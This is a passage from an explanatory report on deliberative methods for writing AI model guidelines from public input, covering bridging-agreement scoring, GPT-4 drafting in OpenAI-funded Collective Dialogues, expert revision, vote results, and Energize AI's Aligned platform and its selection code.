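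The note intercept is the bridging score, because it measures the part of a note's popularity that shared viewpoint does not explain. Suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. A partisan note with an intercept of 0.1 and a slant of 0.4 gets predicted ratings of 0.9 from the +1 raters and 0.1 from the −1 raters. A more balanced note with an intercept of 0.3 and a slant of 0.05 gets 0.75 and 0.65. If 80% of raters are at +1, the partisan note has the higher average predicted rating, 0.74 against 0.73, but the balanced note has the higher bridging score, 0.3 against 0.1.

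Unlike the minimum, the score does not depend on a single small segment. But a model with one viewpoint dimension captures only the main division among raters. If raters divide mainly over whether they like AI, a disagreement between doctors and patients could go unnoticed. Models can use several dimensions, but adding dimensions means estimating more parameters from the same votes.

In the peacebuilding project, Konya and colleagues used both methods, with agreement votes in place of helpfulness ratings. They kept every statement whose lowest agreement in any segment was above a threshold, then added statements with a high intercept and little slant in the Community Notes model. They added these because a statement that bridges the most important division can miss the threshold if predicted agreement is low, perhaps wrongly, in just one of many segments.

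### Noise in the lowest score

With few votes, chance can change the ranking considerably. If true agreement with a statement is 70% and ten people vote on it, the standard error of the measured agreement is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points, so the measured figure will often be 60% or 80%.

Taking the minimum makes this worse, because the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually one that chance has pushed down. If agreement is exactly 70% in each of 20 segments and ten people from each segment vote, the lowest measured agreement will average about 42%. With 100 voters in each segment, it will average about 61%. These figures are for segments sampled separately. Real segments overlap, since the same person has an age, a religion and a party, so the actual effect is smaller. But adding segments still lowers the scores, even when no real disagreement exists.

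Noise also favors statements that nearly everyone accepts. At 95% true agreement, the standard error from ten votes is only about 0.07, so such a statement is less likely than a more contested one to score very low in some segment by chance.

On Remesh, the scores for most segments also depend on predicted votes. Lequeu and colleagues found an average error of about 22 points for the worst-predicted group, which is larger than the 17-point gap between statements B and C in the example.

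The minimum across groups is too low for a typical statement, but selection causes an error in the other direction. When facilitators take the top 20 of 1,000 statements, they tend to pick ones whose estimates happened to be too high, so the selected statements may have less support than their scores suggest. A final vote with new participants corrects for this. In 2023, Konya and colleagues made sure that every segment in the final votes had at least 100 people.

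Facilitators can limit noise earlier by using fewer and larger segments, choosing a soft minimum instead of a plain one, or leaving out statements that too few people have voted on. Each of these steps has drawbacks. For example, a soft minimum lets large majorities make up for some opposition, and a voting threshold tends to remove statements submitted late.

### Slates when no statement bridges

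Sometimes no statement has high agreement in every group. Suppose a third of the participants want the assistant to answer the question about stress, a third want it to ask about an emergency first, and a third want it to give only a medical hotline number. Any statement that chooses one of these will score badly on bridging agreement, but the developer still has to decide what the assistant does.

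Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process does not directly handle such cases. One of their suggestions is to use bridging only during deliberation, to show participants what they have in common, and then choose among workable clauses by counting approvals. This can produce a definite rule, but many people will oppose it.

Another option is a slate like the one the Generative Social Choice team produced, in which a few statements together represent the participants in proportion to their numbers. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, explain two versions of this requirement. Under justified representation, if 300 people get a slate of three statements, any group of at least 100 who all approve the same statement must include someone who approves a statement on the slate. One or two very popular statements can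 meet this requirement, which leaves the rest of the slate unconstrained. Balanced justified representation therefore also assigns every participant to a statement, with about 100 people for each.

Hafid and colleagues used data from Remesh to compare methods for selecting statements and found that no method was best by every measure. For small selections of about one to five statements, a rule that combined balanced representation with a preference for varied statements gave the best compromise between proportional representation and diversity. They warn that selecting for consensus can flatten conflicts and erase minority views.

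A statement on a slate has to satisfy only its own group, so it can be more specific. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) uses this by having a language model write a statement for each group. The model is told to take a single clear stance in great detail and not to summarize several viewpoints. For the chest message, the result might be three precise but incompatible instructions. A developer would learn what the disagreement is about, but would still need a vote, a default or a user setting to choose between them.

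### How agreement can favor vague wording

A simple hypothetical model illustrates why ranking by agreement might favor platitudes. Suppose a clause settles three cases: the original chest message, the same message from a 19-year-old, and the same message from someone who has just been to the gym. Each person in a group independently accepts each verdict with a probability of 0.8, and endorses the clause only if they accept all three. Support is then 0.8³, or about 51%. If the clause settled ten cases, support would be about 11%.

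By contrast, a clause that says the assistant should handle possible emergencies responsibly does not settle any of the three cases, so it gives nobody a verdict to reject. If it starts with 80% support, it stays at 80%.

Ranking statements by bridging agreement, measured as the lowest support in any segment, can penalize specific text more than ranking by average support. Suppose people in one segment accept each verdict independently with a probability of 0.9, people in an equally large segment do so with a probability of 0.7, and people support a clause only if they accept all its verdicts. If a clause settles three cases instead of one, average support falls from 80% to 54%, while minimum support falls from 70% to 34%.

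These results depend on several assumptions, and each is open to challenge:

- **Independent verdicts.** Someone who wants a cautious answer for the original message probably wants one for the 19-year-old too. If the same 80% of people accept all three verdicts, support stays at 80%. The more a clause follows from a single principle that people either share or reject, the smaller the penalty.
- **A veto for every verdict.** Voters may accept a clause they mostly like. If they endorse it when they accept at least two of the three verdicts, support rises to about 90%, which is higher than for any single verdict.
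- **Awareness of the cases.** The model assumes that voters work out what a clause implies. A participant who spends a few seconds on a statement may not think of the gym at all. Specific wording would then cost little support in the vote, and objections would appear only when someone applies the clause.
- **Trust in vague wording.** The model assumes that people accept a clause that settles nothing. A suspicious reader may instead assume that others will interpret it in the worst way. Someone who dislikes being sent to a doctor could read "responsibly" as permission to refuse every medical question.

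With other assumptions, then, specific text can do as well as vague text or better. Whether it does is an empirical question.

### Evidence on vague statements

People who run consensus processes often report that agreement favors general wording, though the reports cited here are informed opinions rather than measurements. In the peacebuilding project, Konya and colleagues wrote that groups typically agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so ranking only by agreement may have a natural bias toward anodyne text. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes a similar loss in panels of experts who answer in rounds until their views converge. The panel settles on general statements without the conditions and caveats that made the experts' judgments useful. *Agora* (2026), about a tool for teaching people to find consensus, scores a statement's quality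 separately from its popularity for this reason. Its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support and low quality.

Examples from the peacebuilding project are mixed on whether ranking by agreement favors general statements. Among its final statements to residents of the region, a general one, that everyone must condemn violence and promote human dignity, had at least 93% agreement on every side. A more contentious one, that everyone must demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion, had at least 84%. This fits a bias toward general text, but the process did not filter out the contentious statement. In the list of demands to world leaders, an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages had at least 92% agreement on every side, slightly more than the vaguer demand to recognize both sides' trauma, at 90%.

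The same participants also ranked the statements, which revealed differences that the agreement votes did not. All five demands to world leaders had between 90% and 94% agreement, but the ceasefire demand ranked far above the others. Among the five statements to residents, the one with the highest agreement, on self-determination for both peoples, ranked fourth, while the one with the lowest, on occupation and settlements, ranked second. People can therefore agree with a statement without thinking it matters much. Asking for a ranking may be an easy way to move platitudes down the list, although this group of about 120 peacebuilders is not typical of the public.

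A statement can also seem vaguer than it is. Blair and colleagues applied their methods to a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. One method's top comment, with 72% approval, was that "something needs to be done to address income inequality" and that the proposal was a good if imperfect start. Although the first half is a platitude, anyone who agreed with the whole comment was supporting a specific policy, the $15 minimum wage.

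Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested the relationship directly. They expected vaguer statements to get more support across groups, because vague wording can postpone a dispute until someone applies the text. To measure ambiguity, they asked raters whether a text permits a given case and whether it prohibits it, and combined the two answers into one judgment. If *x* is the average judgment on a case, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for permitted, the disagreement on that case is:

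*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The score is 0 if all raters reach the same definite verdict and 1 if they split evenly. If 24 of 30 raters think a clause permits an answer and six think it prohibits it, the score is 0.64. A rater who cannot tell counts as half a vote for each verdict, which also raises the score. A text's ambiguity is its average score over all the cases, so a text that is operational in the sense used here is unambiguous.

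Dong and colleagues applied this measure to four Polis conversations, one about regulating Uber in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. In each conversation Polis had found two opinion groups, and the researchers used the lower of the two agreement rates as the bridging score. To reduce noise, they smoothed the rates and, in their main analysis, kept only statements to which at least 20% of each group had responded. That left 63 to 133 statements per conversation.

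Dong and colleagues found no stable positive relationship between ambiguity and bridging in any conversation, whatever response threshold they used. In the energy conversation, more ambiguous statements tended to do somewhat worse at bridging, with rank correlations between −0.14 and −0.30 over a range of thresholds. They consider this only suggestive because it appeared in just one of the four conversations. They propose that an ambiguous statement may fail to reassure either side about what it would mean in practice, which matches the suspicious reader in the toy model.

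Dong and colleagues also looked at statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind that reads the opinions of a small group and drafts statements the whole group might endorse. In an experiment with a representative sample of people in the UK, groups of four or five discussed questions such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and rated the drafts on a seven-point scale. The analysis used the groups whose members started out on both sides of the question. When drafts were more ambiguous, clearly fewer people strongly agreed, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed only a little, so ambiguity made supporters less enthusiastic without winning over many opponents.

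Remesh participants vote on whether they agree with a statement, so their votes may not show when vaguer wording turns strong agreement into slight agreement. To detect this loss, a drafter could ask people how strongly they agree or ask them to rank the statements.

The findings are evidence against a strong bias toward vague text, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Dong and colleagues used a language model to invent the cases and simulate the raters. They compared the simulated raters with real people only on 20 university speech policies, where the rank correlation between the two sets of ambiguity scores was 0.48. By a rough calculation, if the true correlation between ambiguity and bridging were 0.3, a measure that correlates at 0.48 with real ambiguity would show only about 0.14. With around 100 statements, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.2, so an analysis of a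 single conversation could easily miss the relationship, though it is less likely to be missed in all four.

The Polis statements were also proposals about taxis and climate policy, and the researchers scored machine translations of them. The analysis did not adjust for length or extreme language. In the Habermas Machine data, the researchers compared the AI's drafts with one another, not with the participants' written opinions, so the result does not show whether the AI's consensus statements are vaguer than those opinions.

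The question voters answer may matter as much as the formula. Community Notes raters say whether a note is helpful, and they can cite good sources as a reason for a high rating. A note that only tells readers to be careful is hard to disagree with but not very helpful, so asking about helpfulness probably rewards specific text more than asking about agreement would. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares Community Notes before and after X introduced the bridging algorithm. Contributors and notes became less ideologically divided, while notes stayed equally helpful after accounting for ideology. This suggests that ranking for agreement across viewpoints need not make text less useful. However, other things on X may have changed between the two periods, and helpfulness does not directly measure how specific a note is.

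Participants may also write more specific and practical statements as a conversation goes on. The Computational Democracy Project reports this tendency on Polis but gives no figures. Polis conversations last days or weeks, so people have much more time than in a Remesh session to notice that a popular statement doesn't settle anything and write a better one.

Konya and colleagues suggest combining bridging scores with an automatic measure of how concrete a statement is. For example, a facilitator could discard statements below a minimum level of specificity and then rank the rest by their lowest agreement. Dong and colleagues found that asking a language model how ambiguous a text sounds is not good enough. On a set of policies designed to separate how vague a text sounds from how much people disagree when they apply it, the model's ratings nearly reversed the correct order. The case-based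 measure ranked all ten policies that produced agreement as less ambiguous than the ten that did not.

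## Turning agreed statements into policy clauses

The top-ranked statements need editing before they can serve as policy clauses, because many repeat the same idea, some combine several ideas, and participants wrote them quickly and in different styles. In 2023, Konya and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn these statements into draft clauses. Facilitators chose among the drafts, and experts suggested revisions. The public then gave feedback in one further dialogue and voted in another.

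### How GPT-4 wrote the first draft

The team's software handled each open prompt separately. It took the statements with the highest bridging agreement and worked through five steps:

1. GPT-4 summarized the ideas in these statements.
2. GPT-4 wrote policy clauses, using the summary, the statements themselves and two example clauses that the team considered high in quality.
3. For each clause, the software found the statement that best justified it, by comparing meanings and by asking GPT-4.
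4. GPT-4 judged how strongly this statement entailed the clause, and the software converted the judgment into a number from 0 to 1.
5. The software multiplied this number by the statement's bridging agreement to get a justification score.

It then merged the clauses from all the prompts into one list, ranked by justification score, with each clause next to its supporting statement. A run typically produced 30 to 40 clauses.

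Summarizing the statements first could make the clauses less specific. If one participant wants the assistant to ask about breathing and another wants it to ask about arm pain, a short summary will probably mention only "symptoms". GPT-4 also had the original statements when it wrote the clauses, so it could still use details that the summary left out.

Summaries can also lose unusual ideas. The study *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarize 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes their lives. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Scores were lower for participants who believed that most Americans disagreed with them, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions with unusual content also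 scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Randomly split groups of participants differed by at most 0.002.

The bias against minority opinions matters less in the Collective Dialogues process because the ranking removes most of these opinions before GPT-4 sees the list. The loss of unusual content may matter more. Few participants will name three symptoms that should prompt a question about an emergency, but a drafter needs that kind of precise detail to write an operational rule.

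### The justification score

Konya and colleagues give an example from the vaccine run. GPT-4 wrote a clause requiring the AI to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The software matched it with the participant's statement described earlier, which asks for reputable sources and advice to consult a professional when a user is making a health decision. The entailment value was 0.8 and the statement's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the justification score was:

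0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The clause applies to every user, while the statement covers only those making a health decision. The clause also leaves out the advice to consult a professional and adds the links and the peer-reviewed studies. The participant might well accept these changes, but the statement does not strictly entail the clause. A value of 0.8 seems to mean only that the statement supports the clause's main idea.

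Konya and colleagues do not report checking GPT-4's entailment values against human judgments. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, general-purpose language models rated summaries on qualities such as neutrality and how well each summary captured a person's opinion. Their ratings never correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. That task was more subjective than judging entailment, and disagreement among human raters also limits how high the correlation can be. GPT-4 may therefore have been more reliable on entailment, but this would need testing.

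Even accurate entailment values would tend to favor general clauses, because a statement entails vaguer versions of itself but not more specific ones. Suppose participants agree that the assistant should ask about other symptoms before suggesting a cause, with a bridging agreement of 0.72, and GPT-4 drafts two clauses from this statement. The first is to gather relevant information before answering a health question. It follows almost directly from the statement, so its entailment value might be 0.95 and its score 0.68. The second is to ask about sweating, shortness of breath and how long the pain has lasted. None of these details are in the statement, so the entailment value might be 0.6 and the score 0.43.

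These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real problem with the formula. The score is meant to catch ideas that GPT-4 added without participants' support, but it penalizes every addition, including details that would make a clause usable in practice.

The score also uses only the statement that best supports the clause. A clause that combines two popular statements may score poorly because neither entails all of it. Support from 20 statements also earns a clause no more credit than support from one.

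### What a bridging agreement of 0.6 means

Konya and colleagues describe the top statements as points of consensus, a term that usually suggests nearly everyone agrees, or at least that nobody strongly objects. A bridging agreement of 0.6 means that in the segment that liked the statement least, an estimated 60% of people agreed with it, so up to 40% did not. This is a majority in every segment, which is harder to get than an overall majority, but it leaves room for a lot of opposition.

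Majorities like this can support incompatible instructions. Konya and colleagues published some of the answers to a question about what an AI should do when vaccine information is in dispute. One participant wrote that the AI should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. Another wrote that it should say there is a debate and explain the arguments in detail. Estimated agreement with each answer was 55% overall and at least 51% in all seven age, religion and gender segments shown.

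If these estimates are right, at least 10% of participants agreed with both answers. Some may have agreed with anything that sounded cautious, or the predicted votes may have been wrong. A score of 0.6 is only nine points higher than what these two answers received, so on its own it is weak evidence that people have settled on an instruction.

A score of 0.6 can also understate support for the idea behind a statement. Noise pushes down the lowest of many estimates, and participants may reject a statement because of its wording. In the final vote on the vaccine policy, a clause requiring the AI to disclose its information sources, including links, got 92% support.

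### The example clauses in the prompt

The two examples in the clause-writing prompt are general. In one, the AI should "maintain the highest epistemic standards" by making sure its information is accurate, well-sourced and "contextually appropriate". In the other, it should help users engage with political topics "in a meaningful way" and not persuade them of a particular view.

The ban on persuasion is fairly easy to check, but most of the rest is not. For example, the two readers who disagreed about the chest message could each argue that their preferred reply is contextually appropriate.

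The two example clauses in the prompt could have made GPT-4's drafts more general, because language models often imitate examples. The finished clauses mostly share the examples' format, a short title followed by an instruction, but GPT-4 could use that format without being as vague. For instance, its clause on reputable sources includes a request for links, which makes it more specific than either example.

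The team's later work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders provides some indirect evidence that examples matter. Konya and colleagues tried different combinations of English and translated prompts and examples, then asked native speakers to compare the results without knowing which combination produced each one. The reviewers always preferred the version with both the prompt and the examples in their own language. The language of the prompt and examples therefore made a noticeable difference to the drafts, though the reviewers judged content, culture and language, not specificity.

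In some of that project's prompts, the team also told GPT-4 not to copy the example values word for word, evidently because they saw copying as a risk. For the final joint dialogue, the team used a prompt without example statements and asked for wording that was concise but not vague, in a tone similar to the participants'.

The team could easily test the effect of the examples by giving GPT-4 the same statements twice, once with general examples and once with specific ones, and asking readers to apply both sets of clauses to the same cases. If readers disagreed more about the clauses written from general examples, those examples would be partly responsible for the disagreement.

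### Facilitators and experts revise the draft

From the 30 to 40 clauses GPT-4 generated, the facilitators picked 7 to 15 that were diverse, coherent and well justified by the supporting statements. The list was ordered by justification score, but facilitators could still keep a specific clause with a mediocre score. Seeing the supporting statements next to each clause also made it easier to notice when GPT-4 had changed a statement's meaning.

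The facilitators then sent the draft to experts. Across the three runs, these included AI policy experts, doctors, medical researchers, United Nations staff and participants in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines. The experts pointed out unclear wording, gaps and edge cases, and the facilitators revised the text, sometimes more than once.

Konya and colleagues describe one of these revisions in detail. The first draft of the medical policy told the assistant to offer options based on research from "trusted sources", without defining the term. Doctors replied that the AI needed guidance on choosing sources and suggested a ranking. The facilitators added a clause that lists sources from most to least trustworthy:

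1. Medical society guidelines
2. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies
3. Single randomized controlled trials
4. Observational studies
5. Doctors' opinions

For this clause, the division of labor worked much as the team intended. The public set the general aim of reliable information, and the doctors supplied the specifics, including that a medical society's guideline should count for more than a new trial that contradicts it. Most members of the public could not have written this list after a short lesson, and if the clause had used only the phrase "trusted sources," the AI would have had to decide which sources to trust.

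Some Americans distrust medical societies, so for them the ranking is part of the dispute. In the final vote, the clause got 64% support, the second-lowest in the medical policy. A clause in the vaccine policy with the same ranking got 73%. It briefly explains that medical experts write society guidelines after reviewing all the research. The explanation may have helped, but the two votes had different participants and topics, and the vaccine clause also includes a general instruction to use trusted sources.

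The ranking also determines only part of what the assistant should do. For the message about the tight chest, the assistant should prefer a cardiology society's guideline to one doctor's opinion, but the ranking doesn't cover whether it should ask about an emergency before discussing stress.

Another change to the medical policy matters more to users than the order of the sources, but it is harder to trace. In the early draft, the assistant was supposed to "provide potential options". Under the closest clause in the final policy, it should not give treatment advice in general inquiries and should offer information from research instead. Konya and colleagues do not explain whether this change came from the experts, the public or the facilitators. A published record of every edit, with its source and reason, would let readers trace changes like this one.

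### Feedback from a second dialogue

The revised draft went to a new group of 250 to 300 participants. They learned about the issue, read the policy, rated each section, described their concerns, and suggested improvements. The facilitators could then change the text to address the concerns of people who did not support the policy.

Such changes can make a policy more or less specific. Suppose a participant objects that asking every user about an emergency would be annoying. The facilitators could limit the rule to messages that mention certain symptoms, which would make it more specific. Or they could tell the assistant to ask "where appropriate", which might satisfy the objector but would leave the assistant to decide when that is. Konya and colleagues give no example of an edit from this stage, so it is unclear which kind was more common.

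Participants also gave reasons for and against supporting the policy and voted on each other's reasons. The facilitators put a varied selection of the most popular reasons in a "citizens' statement", which they showed to voters in the third dialogue. The idea comes from citizens' panels that review ballot measures, though the team concedes that its version may not meet the same standards of deliberation. The statement at least exposed voters to some criticism of the text before they voted.

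OpenAI reports that every Collective Dialogues session included a small group who felt strongly that an AI should never refuse certain questions, whatever the reason. Majority voting produced results that this group strongly disliked. Ranking statements by their lowest agreement in any segment would not necessarily protect the group either, because its members could be spread across age groups, religions and political parties and remain a minority in every segment.

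### Results of the three runs

In the third dialogue, new participants voted on each clause and then on the policy as a whole.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in all three dialogues | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cost of recruiting participants | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Clauses in the final policy | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Support for the whole policy | 75% | 81% | 78% |
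| Bridging support for the whole policy | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Support for individual clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |

A developer repeating the process would also have to pay for the facilitators' and experts' time.

Some people who did not support a policy were unsure about it rather than opposed. For the medical policy, about 13% of participants were unsure and 12% were opposed, according to a calculation from the published breakdown. True support could be up to ten points lower than measured, because the sample was unusually optimistic about AI.

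Bridging support was within six points of overall support in each run, but it can hide sizable differences between segments. The vaccine policy had 87% support among Democrats and 72% among Republicans. The medical policy had 80% support among men and 70% among women, a gap too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size. Majorities of every group still supported the policies.

The figures also depend on how the team segmented participants. It used age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. In the medical run, 87% of participants who were more excited than concerned about AI supported the policy, compared with 54% of those who were more concerned than excited. If the team had also segmented by opinion about AI, bridging support would have been 54% instead of 70%. For a policy about AI, that opinion may be a more relevant division than age or religion.

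The votes also suggest that people will support a policy despite disliking parts of it. The medical policy as a whole had 75% support, while its least popular clause had 63%, so at least 12% of participants supported the policy without supporting that clause. Adding a specific clause therefore need not lose the support of everyone who objects to it. For the same reason, support for a whole policy is poor evidence of support for any particular instruction in it.

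All three policies include a clause, with small differences in wording, that calls for regular updates as new issues arise and AI improves. According to OpenAI, it was popular with different groups of participants and averaged 85% support. This fits the worry that general text is popular, because the clause doesn't determine how an AI should handle any particular case. But it was not the most popular clause in any of the three policies. In the policy on wars, for example, a clause on protecting individuals' privacy got 94% support, compared with 92% for the clause on updates.

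### The human-rights check and the opinion measures

Konya and colleagues also compared the policies with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They used GPT-4 to classify each pairing of a policy clause with a Declaration clause as consistent, neutral or conflicting. GPT-4 classified no pairs as conflicting. It rated 13% of pairs as consistent for the policy on medical advice, 27% for wars and conflicts, and 15% for vaccines. It rated the rest as neutral.

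This could catch a serious mistake, such as a clause requiring the assistant to treat users differently by race. But the Declaration sets out broad rights, mostly with governments in mind, and most of those rights have little to do with which medical sources a chatbot chooses. A platitude would also pass easily, because text that requires nothing specific rarely conflicts with the Declaration.

The team did not report testing whether GPT-4 could detect deliberately inserted conflicts. Article 19 of the Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information, while under the policy on wars the assistant should refuse some requests for information, such as how to make explosives. Most people would consider that restriction justified, but a strict reviewer might have flagged it as a tension worth examining. The finding of zero conflicts may therefore partly reflect a lenient reviewer.

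The team also asked participants in the third dialogue whether they supported the policy, both before and after they evaluated its clauses. Support rose every time. This is mildly encouraging for specific policy text, since support should have fallen if the details had put people off.

But there are other explanations. Someone who has just approved nine of 11 clauses may feel inconsistent rejecting them as a whole. There was also no comparison group that answered the question twice without evaluating the clauses. Reading a clause is also different from seeing what it does in a particular case. A participant might approve a rule about withholding treatment advice and then object when the assistant refuses to suggest a dose of ibuprofen.

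At the end of each dialogue, participants rated the process. Overall, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 79% believed the team would use their contributions appropriately, and 75% said they would trust the process to create a policy reflecting informed public consensus. Trust was 69% in the first dialogue, 76% in the second and 82% in the third. It may have risen because participants in the later dialogues had seen an actual policy, but they were also different people doing different tasks.

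### The objection to AI drafting

Several philosophers and political theorists doubt that language models should do this kind of work at all. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, examine the Collective Dialogues process and similar projects. They accept that a good summary could help democracy by making large amounts of public input usable. But they worry that language models can invent content, change meanings slightly, or repeat common points while missing the one comment that matters. Human summarizers also make mistakes, but Lazar and Manuali argue that people can be held accountable and that their biases tend to cancel out, whereas one model's bias can affect every process that uses it.

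They have two further objections to letting a model write new proposals. First, approval does not show that a proposal is good, because the proposal may be "vague enough to obscure disagreement". Second, the procedure is opaque, so people who lose have less reason to accept the result. Anyone can recount a vote, but nobody can fully inspect how a model turned 50 statements into a clause, and running the model again may produce a different one. They make the same criticism of using a model to score how similar two statements are, as the justification score does.

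The Collective Dialogues team had already given a partial answer in January 2024, when OpenAI reported the team's finding that combining AI with steps that do not use it, such as expert curation of the clauses and a final vote, made the process efficient while the public still saw it as trustworthy and legitimate. Konya and colleagues made this argument in more detail in the peacebuilding project. They accepted that both AI and human experts can introduce errors and bias, so they had representatives of each side review the drafts before a final vote whose results anyone could recompute. They report that with GPT-4, a drafting step that can take months of negotiation took a few hours.

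These safeguards partly answer the objection. A vote can reveal that GPT-4 has misrepresented what people want, and the vote's result does not depend on how GPT-4 works. The list of supporting statements also makes the drafting less opaque, because a reviewer can compare each clause with something a participant wrote.

Lazar and Manuali point out that people who ratify one set of proposals might have preferred another. The 2023 votes also came at the end of the process, so they measured support but did not lead to further edits. The team set no minimum level of support for keeping a clause, and one with 63% support stayed in the medical policy.

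Voting also does little to keep out platitudes. Expert review is better suited to that, as the doctors' list of sources shows. But the facilitators chose the experts and decided which suggestions to adopt, so although people controlled the text, much of that control belonged to a small group the public had not chosen.

The evidence that the public trusted the process is also limited. OpenAI notes that some participants in the grant program were nervous about AI writing policy and wanted to know when and how it was used. But in one feedback session, just before the question about trust, participants read that "we" had identified points of consensus and created an initial policy, which experts then refined. This explanation did not mention a language model, so the 75% trust figure is not clear evidence that people approved of AI drafting, though the team may have explained GPT-4's role elsewhere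 in the session.

Lazar and Manuali mainly criticize the use of language models in formal political decisions, where people have conflicting interests and a lot to lose. They see little harm in using the models to help the public design chatbots, and they suggest that forums like Collective Dialogues could be useful for informal public discussion. Guidelines for a chatbot are less coercive than laws, and a company can change them quickly. But they can still have serious consequences, such as when the chatbot advises someone who may be having a heart attack, and their effects grow as more people rely on the same model.

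Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who support using AI in deliberation, cite the Collective Dialogues work in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* as an example of how language models can summarize thousands of contributions. They agree with Lazar and Manuali that such models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions, and they defend uses in which AI does not draw conclusions for participants. Grouping similar statements is one such use. Writing a clause is a harder case, because the wording determines what people vote on, even if they are free to reject it.

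A comparison with human drafting would help settle how much the use of AI matters. A facilitator could give the same top statements to a language model and an experienced policy writer, then have participants vote on which draft they prefer without knowing who wrote which. Independent readers could also apply each draft to the same set of cases, and their verdicts would show whether the model's draft is vaguer.

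## Letting participants propose and rate guidelines directly

In the Collective Dialogues process, GPT-4 drafts the clauses and a few facilitators choose which ones the public sees. On Aligned, a platform from the startup Energize AI, participants propose the clauses, called guidelines. No facilitators screen them, and other participants' ratings determine which ones enter the finished document, called a constitution.

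### How a proposal enters the constitution

*Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee's notes on the September 2023 presentations at OpenAI, describes a process in which a participant proposes a guideline and an AI model refines the wording, avoiding partisan language. Other participants rate the result, and an algorithm based on Community Notes selects guidelines that appeal across viewpoints. The team had considered a shared Google Doc but thought the input would be too messy.

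Rewording a proposed guideline could make it clearer or vaguer. Suppose a participant proposes that the assistant should stop nannying adults who ask about stress and just answer them. An instruction to avoid partisan language would allow this to become "answer the user's question before raising other concerns," which still tells the assistant what to do. It would also allow "respect users' autonomy," which no longer settles how to reply to the message about the tight chest.

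Energize AI's *Aggregation Module* (2023) contains the code for the selection step. It records a rating as 1 if the participant found the guideline helpful and 0 otherwise, then fits the Community Notes model described earlier, with a single viewpoint dimension. A guideline enters the constitution if it meets three conditions:

- Its intercept, the part of its popularity that shared viewpoint does not explain, is above 0.375.
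- It has at least five ratings.
- At least 80% of its ratings are "helpful".

A guideline's intercept depends on how its ratings compare with those of the other guidelines. If every participant rated every guideline helpful, the model would attribute the high ratings equally to the baseline, the raters and the guidelines, so each guideline would get an intercept of about 0.32 and none would pass. If half the guidelines had 95% helpful ratings and half had 40%, and ratings did not differ by viewpoint, the popular half would get about 0.45 and pass. A platitude is therefore more likely to pass among contested proposals than among other platitudes.

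A new guideline could also pass or miss the 0.375 threshold by chance at first. Its intercept starts at a random value between 0 and 1, which training corrects in small steps. In the run saved with the code, training stopped after 100 steps. For a guideline with 1% of all the ratings, this would close only about a fifth of the gap between the starting value and the value that fits the ratings. Later runs continue from the saved values, so the error shrinks over time.

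Five ratings also give only a rough estimate of a guideline's approval. If four of five people find a guideline helpful, a 95% confidence interval for its true approval runs from about 38% to 96%. A guideline that 70% of people would find helpful has a 53% chance of reaching the 80% floor with five ratings, but less than a 2% chance with 100.

Energize AI recruited participants through Prolific, as the Collective Dialogues team did. Its code can optionally download their demographic data, but only after selecting the guidelines. The attendee at the presentation wondered whether the algorithm adjusted for minorities or simply went by numbers. The algorithm corrects for the main division in viewpoint in the ratings, but it does not check support within any demographic segment. If a group making up 15% of the raters found a guideline unhelpful, the guideline could still meet the 80% floor. The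 viewpoint term would also miss the group's objection if it did not follow the main division.

### The test with 680 participants

In *Aligned*, Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues (2023) report that initial tests with 680 participants produced a constitution of 30 guidelines with 93% "overall support". IQ.wiki's article on the company's founder, *Ethan Shaotran*, says he later announced the same percentage for 700 users worldwide, so the sample was apparently international.

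The paper's abstract does not define "overall support." The 93% could be the average share of helpful ratings, or it could come from a separate question about the whole constitution. It could also be the average "consensus score," which the code calculates for each accepted guideline by combining its share of helpful ratings with its intercept.

If the 93% figure is the average share of helpful ratings, the selection rule explains much of it. Guidelines needed at least 80% helpful ratings to be accepted, so the average for accepted guidelines had to be at least 80%, however much people disagreed about the rejected ones. Comparing 93% with the 75% to 81% support for the three Collective Dialogues policies would then be misleading, because new participants voted on those policies after the team had finished the text.

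Whatever the 93% measures, it does not show whether the guidelines are operational.

### What a shorter process does to specificity

Unlike a full collective dialogue, Aligned needs no moderator or drafting team, and people can add guidelines at any time. Ongoing input is useful because public opinion is not stable. OpenAI reports that many of its grant teams saw views change frequently, even from day to day. It concludes that a process should both go deep enough to capture values that rarely change and be sensitive enough, or recur often enough, to detect real shifts in opinion.

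A continuous platform is well suited to detecting shifts in opinion, but Aligned's code limits how fast it responds to them. The code gives old and new ratings the same weight, so a guideline with 500 ratings could stay in the constitution long after people changed their minds about it.

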